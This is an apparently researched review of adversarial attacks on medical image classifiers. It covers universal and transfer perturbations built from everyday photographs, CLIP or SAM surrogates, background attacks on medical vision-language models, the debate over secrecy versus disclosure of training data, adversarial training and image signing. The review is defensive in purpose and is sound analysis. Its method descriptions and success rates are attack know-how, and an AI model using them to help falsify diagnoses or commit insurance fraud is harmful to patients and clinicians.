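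*Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification* (Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto, 2021) computed universal perturbations for classifiers of skin photographs, chest X-rays and OCT scans, which use light to image cross-sections of the retina. All the classifiers were pretrained on ImageNet, and most of the tests used Inception-v3. The algorithm goes through the training images one at a time, adds an FGSM step for each, and keeps the running total within a size limit. For skin photographs and X-rays, the limit was 4% of the average image length (the square root of the sum of an image's squared pixel values), which is a typical change of about 5 to 7 out of 255 per pixel.

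In *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* (2022), the same three researchers replaced the medical images with everyday photographs, 100,000 from ImageNet and 100,000 from Open Images, a separate public collection. The table gives fooling rates for Inception-v3. Its first and last rows come from the 2021 study.

| Source of the perturbation | Skin photographs | Retinal OCT | Chest X-rays |
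|---|---|---|---|
| Medical training images | 92% | 74% | 82% |
| ImageNet | about 80% | about 60% | about 50% |
| Open Images | about 80% | about 40% | about 50% |
| Random noise | 14% | 3% | 2% |

The OCT figures make the photographs look more useful to an attacker than they are, because the OCT perturbations could change each pixel by about 20/255, compared with about 15/255 for the other two rows. Even so, perturbations made from photographs of dogs and furniture were far more harmful than random noise.

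The 50% for X-rays looks like a half-failure, but the perturbation made the classifier call nearly every X-ray normal. Half the test patients were healthy, so their answers did not change, while almost all the pneumonia cases disappeared. The researchers also computed perturbations that aim for one chosen answer. This table gives the share of test images that received that answer from Inception-v3:

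| Chosen answer | Medical images | ImageNet | Open Images | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin: harmless mole | 97.9% | 98.8% | 99.1% | 64.1% |
| Skin: melanoma | 97.1% | 97.1% | 96.6% | 14.5% |
| OCT: normal | 98.2% | 98.2% | 99.4% | 27.6% |
| OCT: abnormal new blood vessels | 99.3% | 99.2% | 99.3% | 26.5% |
| X-ray: normal | 99.3% | 97.6% | 97.0% | 55.7% |
| X-ray: pneumonia | 97.8% | 60.0% | 62.8% | 45.0% |

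Medical images gave a clear advantage over everyday photographs only in attacks meant to produce a pneumonia diagnosis. The researchers attribute this to the classifier already labelling about 80% of the everyday photographs as pneumonia, which left the algorithm few photographs to push towards that answer, so it rarely updated the perturbation. A better-balanced set of photographs might remove the advantage. The gap between medical images and everyday photographs differed for other architectures. Against VGG16, for example, the ImageNet perturbation produced melanoma diagnoses for only 10.5% of skin images, about the same as noise.

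### The attacker still needed the model

All of these perturbations were computed from the target model's own gradients, so they are white-box attacks and don't show that an attack transfers from a surrogate trained on photographs. An attacker with full access can already run FGSM or PGD on a single X-ray without any training data. The 2022 study adds that such an attacker can prepare one perturbation before seeing any medical image and then use it on every patient's image.

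The researchers argue that full access is realistic because developers often publish medical models, and hospitals may share models instead of patient data. This is a fair point about published models, but it doesn't apply to a company that keeps its model private.

In the 2021 study, Hirano and colleagues tested whether perturbations computed on Inception-v3 with medical images transferred to six other architectures trained on the same images. The average fooling rate was about 45% for skin images, 10% for X-rays and 2% for OCT. On OCT, the attack was hardly better than noise even though the training data matched. Perturbations computed from photographs would probably do no better in this test, although newer universal attacks, such as the one on tissue encoders, transfer much better.

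The 2022 study also trained Inception-v3 from random weights to test whether ImageNet pretraining causes the weakness. Even with the perturbation limit doubled, the ImageNet perturbations fooled these networks on only 50% of skin images and 22% of X-rays. But perturbations made from medical images also worked less well on X-rays, with a fooling rate of 46%, so the X-ray network was harder to fool in general. On OCT, perturbations from both sources had a fooling rate of about 75%. Pretraining therefore explains at most part of the weakness.

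### Surrogates trained on other subjects

Experiments on everyday photographs provide better evidence about transfer without shared data. Inkawhich and colleagues built two collections from ImageNet, A and B, with 15 classes each. The collections shared ten classes but no images, and even the shared classes had different contents. "Bird" meant magpies and jays in one, robins and chickadees in the other. The surrogate was a ResNet-50 and the target a DenseNet-121, with a perturbation limit of 16/255. These are the rates at which the target gave the particular wrong answer that the attacker had chosen:

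| Target's data | Attack | Surrogate with the same data | Surrogate with the other data | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | On the final answer | 19.2% | 11.4% | 59% |
| A | On features in several layers | 77.8% | 56.2% | 72% |
| B | On the final answer | 21.4% | 11.7% | 55% |
| B | On features in several layers | 78.5% | 63.1% | 80% |

The stronger attack changes the image until the surrogate's intermediate layers represent it as they would an image of the chosen class. It worked better with surrogates trained on mismatched data than the ordinary attack did with matched surrogates. The matched surrogates were trained on the target's own images, so the losses from switching to mismatched data also include the effect of no longer sharing those images.

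Differences in label sets also affected success rates. One surrogate was trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, including every photograph in the target's training set, while the target used only 15 broad classes. Against the target trained on B, the best attack on the surrogate's final output succeeded 5.2% of the time, compared with 27.8% when the labels and data matched. An attack on the surrogate's features alone succeeded 45.5% of the time, compared with 75.4% when they matched. A surrogate's final layer depends heavily on its list of classes, so an attack on earlier layers loses a smaller share of its success when the lists differ.

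Li, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *CDTA*, went further and used ImageNet surrogates against classifiers of comics, flowers, birds and food. They trained the 16 targets from scratch, so the two sides shared no pretrained weights. Their own surrogate learned without labels, by matching differently altered copies of the same photograph with the fine detail filtered out. The attack then disrupts the surrogate's features at several depths. Average success rates at 16/255 were:

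| Target's task | Iterative FGSM with momentum, ordinary ImageNet classifier | New attack and surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 44.7% | 94.2% |
| Comics | 35.2% | 83.8% |
| Birds | 18.3% | 81.6% |
| Flowers | 16.8% | 27.8% |

The success rate counts any wrong answer, so it may include some errors that the targets would have made without an attack. Those errors can't account for most of the success rate, since weaker attacks on the same targets had much lower rates.

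It is hard to say where a medical task would fall in this table. ImageNet contains many birds and dishes but very few flowers and hardly any comics. The shortage of flowers does not readily explain their poor result, because comics had a better one. Li and colleagues did not test medical images, and X-rays look less like photographs than any of these four subjects. They also trained no surrogates on the targets' own data, so their results include no matched attack for comparison.

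### Starting from the target's own base model

An attacker who knows which public model the developer started from is more likely to succeed. *Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024) describes an attacker who has that base model and the image to be altered, but no details of how the developer adapted the model.

Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models*, tested such an attack on a version of SAM adapted to outline organs in abdominal CT scans. SAM, the Segment Anything Model, is a public network that outlines objects in photographs. The attack used the public SAM as its only surrogate.

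Their analysis shows how adaptation separates the two gradients. Let $J_i$ be the derivative of the public model's layer $i$, and $H_i$ the change that adaptation makes to it. If $v$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the final features, the chain rule gives

$$g_{\text{public}} = v\prod_i J_i, \qquad g_{\text{adapted}} = v\prod_i (J_i + H_i)$$

The attacker doesn't know $H_i$, so the new attack replaces it with random changes proportional to $J_i$ to find a perturbation that would still work after many possible adaptations.

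The measure of damage was the Dice score, which is 100 when the model's outline matches the expert's exactly. The perturbation limit was 10/255.

| Attack through the public SAM | Dice score on CT scans |
|---|---|
| None | 81.88 |
| Iterative FGSM with momentum | 40.83 |
| Best earlier transfer attack | 25.7 |
| Momentum attack with random layer changes | 6.34 |
| Same, starting from a universal perturbation | 5.22 |

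The universal perturbation came from 20,000 everyday photographs and contributed little here. Allowing for unknown adaptations made most of the difference.

The attack succeeded without any CT training data, but the target was unusually close to the base model it was built from, because its developers had adapted the image encoder with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. The target also outlined organs, which is a different task from diagnosis. Xia and colleagues did not train a surrogate on CT scans, so their experiment can't show how much more damage an attacker with such data would have done.

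### Public vision-language models as surrogates

An attacker may not know which base model the developer used, or the developer may not have used a public one. The attacker can instead use a general model trained on a wide range of subjects. CLIP, released by OpenAI in 2021, was trained on images and captions from the web to score how well a picture matches a text. It can sort images into classes named in words, without further training.

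Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, used a single public version of CLIP to compute universal perturbations that push images towards a chosen class. Let $E_I$ and $E_T$ be CLIP's encoders for images and text. For a photograph $x$ of class $y$ and a chosen class $t$, the method increases the similarity between two directions:

$$\operatorname{sim}\big(E_I(x+\rho) - E_I(x),\; E_T(t) - E_T(y)\big)$$

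The change in the picture should therefore resemble the change in meaning from, for example, "monkey" to "hen". The photographs came from public collections that shared no classes with the target's data, though the attacker still needed the names of the target's classes.

The attack by Xu and colleagues made ImageNet classifiers give the attacker's chosen answer 69.7% of the time on average. The best earlier method achieved 66.9% with a surrogate trained on ImageNet, but only 28.2% with CLIP. A good enough attack using a general model can therefore match older attacks that used the target's own training data. But Xu and colleagues set the perturbation limit at 32/255, and their ten volunteers could usually see the changes at that level. On CIFAR-10, lowering the limit to 16/255 reduced the success rate from 96% to 71%.

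This test is also easier for CLIP than a medical one would be, because captioned photos of hens and monkeys are common on the web, where CLIP's training data comes from. CLIP may represent medical terms poorly. Xu and colleagues found that as few as four example images per class could replace unfamiliar class names, with success rates above 90%. Someone attacking a hospital's classifier might therefore need a few medical images, but not a training set.

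Using more public models can also improve transfer. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) computes universal perturbations on a large pool of CLIP-style models, selecting suitable models at each step. It reports that the perturbations transfer across datasets, subjects and tasks.

### Medical vision-language models as targets

Some newer medical systems answer questions about an image in words instead of choosing from a list of diagnoses. In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) attacked six vision-language models, two of them medical, using 1,000 images, including X-rays, CT and MRI scans, skin images and ultrasound. The surrogates were four public CLIP models. The attack changed only the background outside the diseased area, drawing the model's attention away from the disease and towards a false diagnosis.

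A language model graded how far each answer had moved to a wrong but plausible diagnosis. At 16/255, two general open models, InternVL and Qwen2.5-VL, scored 0.79 and 0.75. The medical models scored lower, with 0.68 for BioMedLlama-Vision and 0.39 for MedVLM-R1. This fits the idea that medical training makes a target less similar to a general surrogate. But MedVLM-R1 also reasons step by step before answering. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model that does the same, scored only about 0.47. Ghosh and colleagues credit reasoning for the resistance.

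These scores are not attack success rates. In a separate test on 100 chest X-rays, over 90% of BioMedLlama-Vision's answers were wrong after the attack, but some may have been wrong before it. The results for commercial models are also uncertain. The paper reports the same combined score for damage and image quality, 0.408, on both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It describes the GPT-5 score as nearly double the 0.225 of the best earlier attack, but its table lists an earlier attack on GPT-5 at 0.330.

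The attacker in this study also relied on medical data indirectly, using MedSAM, a public tool trained on medical images, to locate the area to leave untouched. An attacker can download such a tool without collecting any patients' images.

### Whether shared base models make the attacker's data matter less

An attacker who starts from the same base model as the target already has part of the target's training. In experiments by Bortsova and colleagues, shared ImageNet pretraining made attacks transfer much better for retinal photographs and X-rays, but not for tissue images. The SAM attack transferred to a medical target without using any medical training images.

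An attack by Arakelyan and colleagues that needs only the public base model is the most direct evidence that the attacker's choice of data matters less when attacker and defender share a base model. They also report that it beat a strong query-based attack, but they allowed that attack only ten queries per image, far too few for a fair comparison. Their attacks through trained surrogate models were less effective on pets and flowers, the more specialized subjects.

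In those experiments, attacks transferred less well when the target was fully retrained, so how developers adapt a model may matter as much as which base model they choose. Fully retraining large models is expensive, so light adaptation will probably become more common, and it leaves more of the public model intact for an attacker to exploit. Attacks don't require a shared base model, though, since Li and colleagues' targets didn't have one.

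None of the experiments on medical classifiers covered here tests whether lacking the defender's kind of data hinders an attacker less when the surrogate and target share a base model. Testing this would require attacking the same target through surrogates trained on matched medical data, mismatched medical data and photographs, with each surrogate built once from the target's base model and once from a different one.

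## How much protection a data mismatch gives

Attackers may not need medical images, but keeping training data private may still hinder them. Bortsova and colleagues conclude from their patient split that it does, as long as the attacker is an outsider who cannot get the data and the classifiers are otherwise alike. They therefore advise developers to keep training data private, which conflicts with what hospitals and regulators want to know.

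### The case for secrecy

Bortsova and colleagues start with two questions about the people who will use a classifier. Might they gain from manipulating its output, and could they alter its input without anyone noticing? If the answer to both is yes, they advise the developer to add established defences and to make a similar surrogate harder to train:

| Advice | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Withhold | Architecture, starting weights, names of public datasets used, details of patients, scanners and protocols |
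| Keep open | Evaluation methods and a description of the evaluation data |
| Rely on less, if performance allows | Popular architectures, ImageNet pretraining, public training data |

They recommend these measures only as a supplement to explicit defences, and they accept that the measures may reduce accuracy. Their own retinal classifiers, for example, would have been less accurate without pretraining.

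Of these items, the evidence is strongest for pretraining, which made attacks transfer much better on retinal photographs and X-rays. The patient split gives moderate support for keeping the images private, but none for hiding the scanners and protocols, because both halves of each dataset came from the same machines. Hiding those details helps only if an attacker who knew them could collect better-matched images and those images would strengthen the attack. Nobody seems to have tested whether better-matched images strengthen attacks on X-rays, retinal photographs or CT scans. Hiding the architecture probably achieves less than it did in 2021, since newer attacks transfer well between architectures.

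### The case for disclosure

A hospital needs to know which patients and scanners a classifier's training images came from, even if no one ever attacks the classifier. For example, an X-ray classifier trained on NIH data missed nearly all edema cases at Stanford. A hospital that knew all the training images came from one centre could check the classifier's thresholds on its own patients before using it.

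Bortsova and colleagues make an exception for evaluation data, which partly meets this need. If the developer evaluated the classifier on images from Philips scanners, a hospital with Philips scanners can look up the result. However, developers often take their training and evaluation images from the same hospitals, so describing the evaluation data may reveal much about the training data they wanted to hide.

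In *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022), from the nuclear medicine department of a Swiss university hospital, argue for disclosure from the user's perspective. They compare AI to radiotherapy, where the manufacturer has duties under the device's certification and the clinic runs its own quality checks. To run such checks on AI, clinics need the vendor's robustness tests and its threat model, which states the goals, knowledge and abilities of the attackers the system should withstand. Mercolli and colleagues would also like to see the risk assessments behind the system's approval, but they don't expect companies to disclose their products fully.

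A company can therefore describe its training data without releasing any images, for example by reporting the number of patients and the hospitals and scanners the images came from. The disagreement is over whether this description helps attackers enough to justify withholding it from users.

### What US regulators ask for

According to *AI as health care*, a commentary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the FDA's guidance on AI-enabled devices calls for developers to describe the model's architecture transparently and to validate the model across representative populations. This conflicts with the advice to withhold the architecture, at least if the description becomes public, but a developer could give it to the regulator alone. The guidance does not seem to have been final or binding yet when the FDA placed the final version on the B-list of its publication agenda.

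The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), issued on 3 February, explicitly covers devices that contain AI. Its recommendations are not binding, but it also explains a law that applies to anyone seeking approval for a device that can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. They must show that they have processes to keep the device secure and supply a list of its software components. That list would not identify the patients in the training data.

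The guidance recommends a threat model that states its assumptions. Its example assumes an adversary who controls the hospital network and can alter, drop and replay the data passing through it. Such an adversary could change an image on its way from the scanner to the classifier.

For each weakness, the developer can either assume the worst about how easily an attacker could exploit it, or justify a milder assumption for the product's whole life. Assuming that attackers lack suitable data is a milder assumption, so the developer would have to argue that the data will stay private for as long as hospitals use the device, and that no other data will work as well. The FDA warns that weaknesses tend to become easier to exploit over a device's lifetime.

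### Why training data make a poor secret

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a 2019 guide by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, applies Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which says that designers should assume attackers know how a system works and should rely only on small secrets such as keys. A good secret is easy to replace after a leak, and attackers cannot work it out by querying the system.

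Training data are hard to replace after a leak. A company would need to collect images from new patients, retrain the classifier and show that it still works. Regulation can make the last step easier. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers plans that, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens, describe future changes to an AI device and how the company will assess them. But if the new patients come from the same hospitals, the attacker still has data from the same population. In the patient-split experiment, attacks made with such data kept most of their effect on retinal photographs and X-rays.

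Query access can also make matching training data less important to an attacker. Besides using queries to estimate the gradient, the attacker can label other images with the target model's predictions and train a surrogate on them. This removes the annotation mismatch, although the images may still come from different scanners than the target's training data.

Leaks are a realistic concern. Bortsova and colleagues cite a 2020 investigation that found more than 45 million medical images on over 2,000 unprotected servers in 67 countries, accessible without hacking tools. They add that people who commit healthcare fraud often already work in the healthcare system. A radiologist at a hospital that supplied training images may have legitimate access to the archive they came from.

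### Worst-case and realistic tests

The disagreement about secrecy also affects how to test a classifier. The guide by Carlini and colleagues recommends testing against an attacker who knows everything about the classifier and its defences. The aim is to measure the worst-case loss:

$$L_{\text{worst}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{|\delta_i| \leq \epsilon} \ell(h(x+\delta), y)\right]$$

The maximum covers every change $\delta$ that alters no pixel by more than $\epsilon$. A realistic test instead uses the particular change $\hat{\delta}(x)$ that an attacker computes on a surrogate:

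$$L_{\text{transfer}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\ell(h(x+\hat{\delta}(x)), y)\right]$$

$L_{\text{transfer}}$ cannot exceed $L_{\text{worst}}$, because $\hat{\delta}(x)$ is one of the changes the maximum is taken over. A classifier that withstands the fully informed attacker will therefore withstand one with mismatched data, but a classifier that withstands the mismatched attacker may still fail against the fully informed one.

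In practice, nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so testers use the strongest attack they can find. If that attack is weak, the classifier looks safer than it is. Some defences only distort the gradient, which makes FGSM and PGD fail even though harmful changes still exist. The tester then has to design an attack for that defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) does this for thirteen published defences to check whether their original tests were adequate.

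Bortsova and colleagues want a realistic estimate as well. They recommend varying the surrogate's data, architecture and starting weights to find out what a likely attacker could achieve. An estimate of this kind can mislead if a company reports nothing else. Suppose two companies test their classifiers with the same attack method and perturbation size, and get these invented success rates:

| Attacker's position | Classifier A | Classifier B |
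|---|---|---|
| Surrogate trained on another hospital's data | 12% | 18% |
| Surrogate trained on the defender's data | 60% | 24% |
| Full access to the classifier | 99% | 35% |

If both training sets leak, the attack success rate rises fivefold against A but by only a third against B. A's result depended on the attacker having poor data, whereas B's depended much less on what the attacker knew. If the companies publish only the first row, a hospital will not see this difference and will think that A is safer. The 12% also applies only to the surrogate that the company chose, and an attacker who combined several might do much better.

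Reporting only worst-case results also has a drawback, because nearly all undefended classifiers fail in the worst case. All three of Finlayson and colleagues' classifiers failed, but the skin classifier kept much more of its accuracy under a transfer attack than the retinal one did. A hospital choosing between undefended systems would learn more from the transfer results, but it would also need to know that neither system could withstand an informed attacker.

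Worst-case tests are useful even where an attack is unlikely. Mercolli and colleagues recommend them to check how a system behaves under extreme conditions. In their guide, Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random tests would have only about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, while an attacker searches for one deliberately.

### Adversarial training when the data differ

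Adversarial training aims to lower the worst-case loss directly by teaching the network to classify attacked images correctly. The question is whether it still helps when the attacker's data differ from the defender's. The two most relevant studies used everyday photographs and faces, not medical images.

In the larger follow-up to DUMB, Marchiori and colleagues compared ordinary training with nine defensive strategies. They trained each defended network on a mix of 80% clean and 20% altered images, and tested 13 attacks in about 130,000 evaluations.

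The best strategy overall increased the perturbation size during training and computed new attacks against the network as it learned. It often reduced the success of the strongest attacks by more than 60%. Most strategies barely affected performance on clean images.

However, in 20.53% of evaluations the defended network was easier to fool than the undefended one. Marchiori and colleagues describe this as most frequent when architecture and class balance both differed, with 32.00% for the same image source and 28.70% for different sources. But those figures are shares of all the failures, and these two cases also contain half of all the surrogate-target pairs. Dividing by the number of pairs gives these approximate failure rates:

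| | Same architecture | Different architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Same image source | 11% | 26% |
| Different image source | 12% | 24% |

A different image source barely changed how often the defence backfired, while a different architecture roughly doubled the rate. This calculation assumes that the overall rate of 20.53% covers the same evaluations as the breakdown by case.

Most of the failures were also minor, since they mainly involved attacks that had rarely worked before the defence. If an attack fools the classifier on 2% of images before the defence and 3% after, this counts as a 50% deterioration. When the original attack had succeeded more than about 80% of the time, the average deterioration was under 3%.

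These rates measure how often the defence backfired, not how much it helped when it worked. The defence helped markedly less against the stronger attacks when the image sources differed in the task of telling men from women, which is the task most like a difficult diagnosis. The other two tasks showed this less clearly.

The January 2026 deepfake study by Serrano and colleagues tested five detectors and three attacks with a perturbation size of 9/255. The table gives average attack success rates for some of the study's eleven defensive strategies. "Familiar" images come from the collection used to train all the detectors and surrogates.

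| Attacks used in training | Familiar images, same architecture | Familiar images, different architecture | Unfamiliar images, same architecture | Unfamiliar images, different architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| FGSM | 31.5% | 37.1% | 66.1% | 66.0% |
| PGD | 20.2% | 34.2% | 58.4% | 59.9% |
| PGD from several surrogates | 16.1% | 14.4% | 55.7% | 54.1% |
| All three attacks from several surrogates | 5.2% | 6.2% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

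The most varied training nearly eliminated successful attacks on familiar images but did not help on unfamiliar ones. The medical equivalent of an unfamiliar image would be one from a scanner missing from the classifier's training data. As in the tests without a defence, the attack success rates include errors the detectors would have made without an attack, and no attacker had different training data from the defender.

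The study's measure of improvement can also be misleading. The study reports that PGD training reduced attack success by 10.3% for unfamiliar images and the same architecture, even though the average success rate rose from 53.0% to 58.4%. This is probably because the study averaged the percentage changes of individual detectors and attacks, which gives extra weight to cases with low initial success rates.

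Both studies computed their gradient-based attacks on undefended networks. Even when the surrogate shared the target's data and architecture, the attacker did not have the defended network's gradient, so the results are not worst-case bounds. An attacker who expected the defence could adversarially train the surrogate too.

None of the medical studies covered here tests adversarial training against a surrogate trained on mismatched data. Joel and colleagues tested their defended lung nodule classifier only against white-box attacks, and Curl and colleagues compared architectures with the same pretraining. Bortsova and colleagues note that pretraining on adversarial examples made from ImageNet can make a network more robust against white-box attacks, but that its effect on transfer is unknown. The network would learn from more varied altered images, but an attacker could use the same pretraining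 to build a more similar surrogate.

### Protections that don't depend on the attacker's data

A hospital can also try to stop altered images from reaching the classifier, for example by having the scanner digitally sign each image when it saves it. The scanner computes a hash, a short code that changes if any pixel changes by even 1/255, and signs it with a private key. The classifier's software then computes the hash of the image it receives and uses the scanner's public key to check the signature. If an attacker has altered the image, the check fails, no matter how well the attack would have transferred.

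The signing key meets both of Carlini and colleagues' conditions for a good secret because the hospital can replace it and an attacker cannot work it out from the signed images. Signing also fits the FDA guidance, which lists authenticity among its security objectives and recommends controls for cryptography and data integrity.

Signing does not protect an image before the scanner signs it, so malware on the scanner could alter the pixels first. A dishonest dermatologist, who controls his own camera, could display an altered photograph on a screen and photograph the screen. The new picture would have a valid signature, although rephotographing might spoil a faint perturbation. The signature also has to cover the patient's identity and the time of the scan. Otherwise, an attacker could substitute a genuine signed image of someone else.

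Ordinary image processing is another difficulty, because compressing, resizing or converting an image changes its pixels and invalidates the signature. Each program that does this must check the old signature and add its own, and an attacker who controls one of those programs can sign a false image. Old scanners that cannot sign images leave another gap if the hospital accepts their images unsigned. Bortsova and colleagues cite a 2018 report in which imaging systems had the most security problems of any connected medical devices, partly because of outdated infrastructure.

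Access controls can limit who may change an image, and logs can record who did. Both protect against outsiders better than against staff whose jobs require them to edit images. Software that looks for signs of an attack, such as unusual uncertainty in the classifier's answer, can catch some altered images from either group. But Bortsova and colleagues warn that attackers who know about such a detector can easily design attacks that evade it.

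A doctor's independent reading is useful because faint perturbations that fool a classifier rarely change what a person sees. Reading every image would remove much of the benefit of automation, so an insurer might check a random sample. If it checks 5% of claims and someone submits 50 altered images, there is a 92% chance that a doctor will review at least one. The doctor may still miss the fraud if the case is borderline, and someone who alters only one image has a 95% chance of avoiding review.
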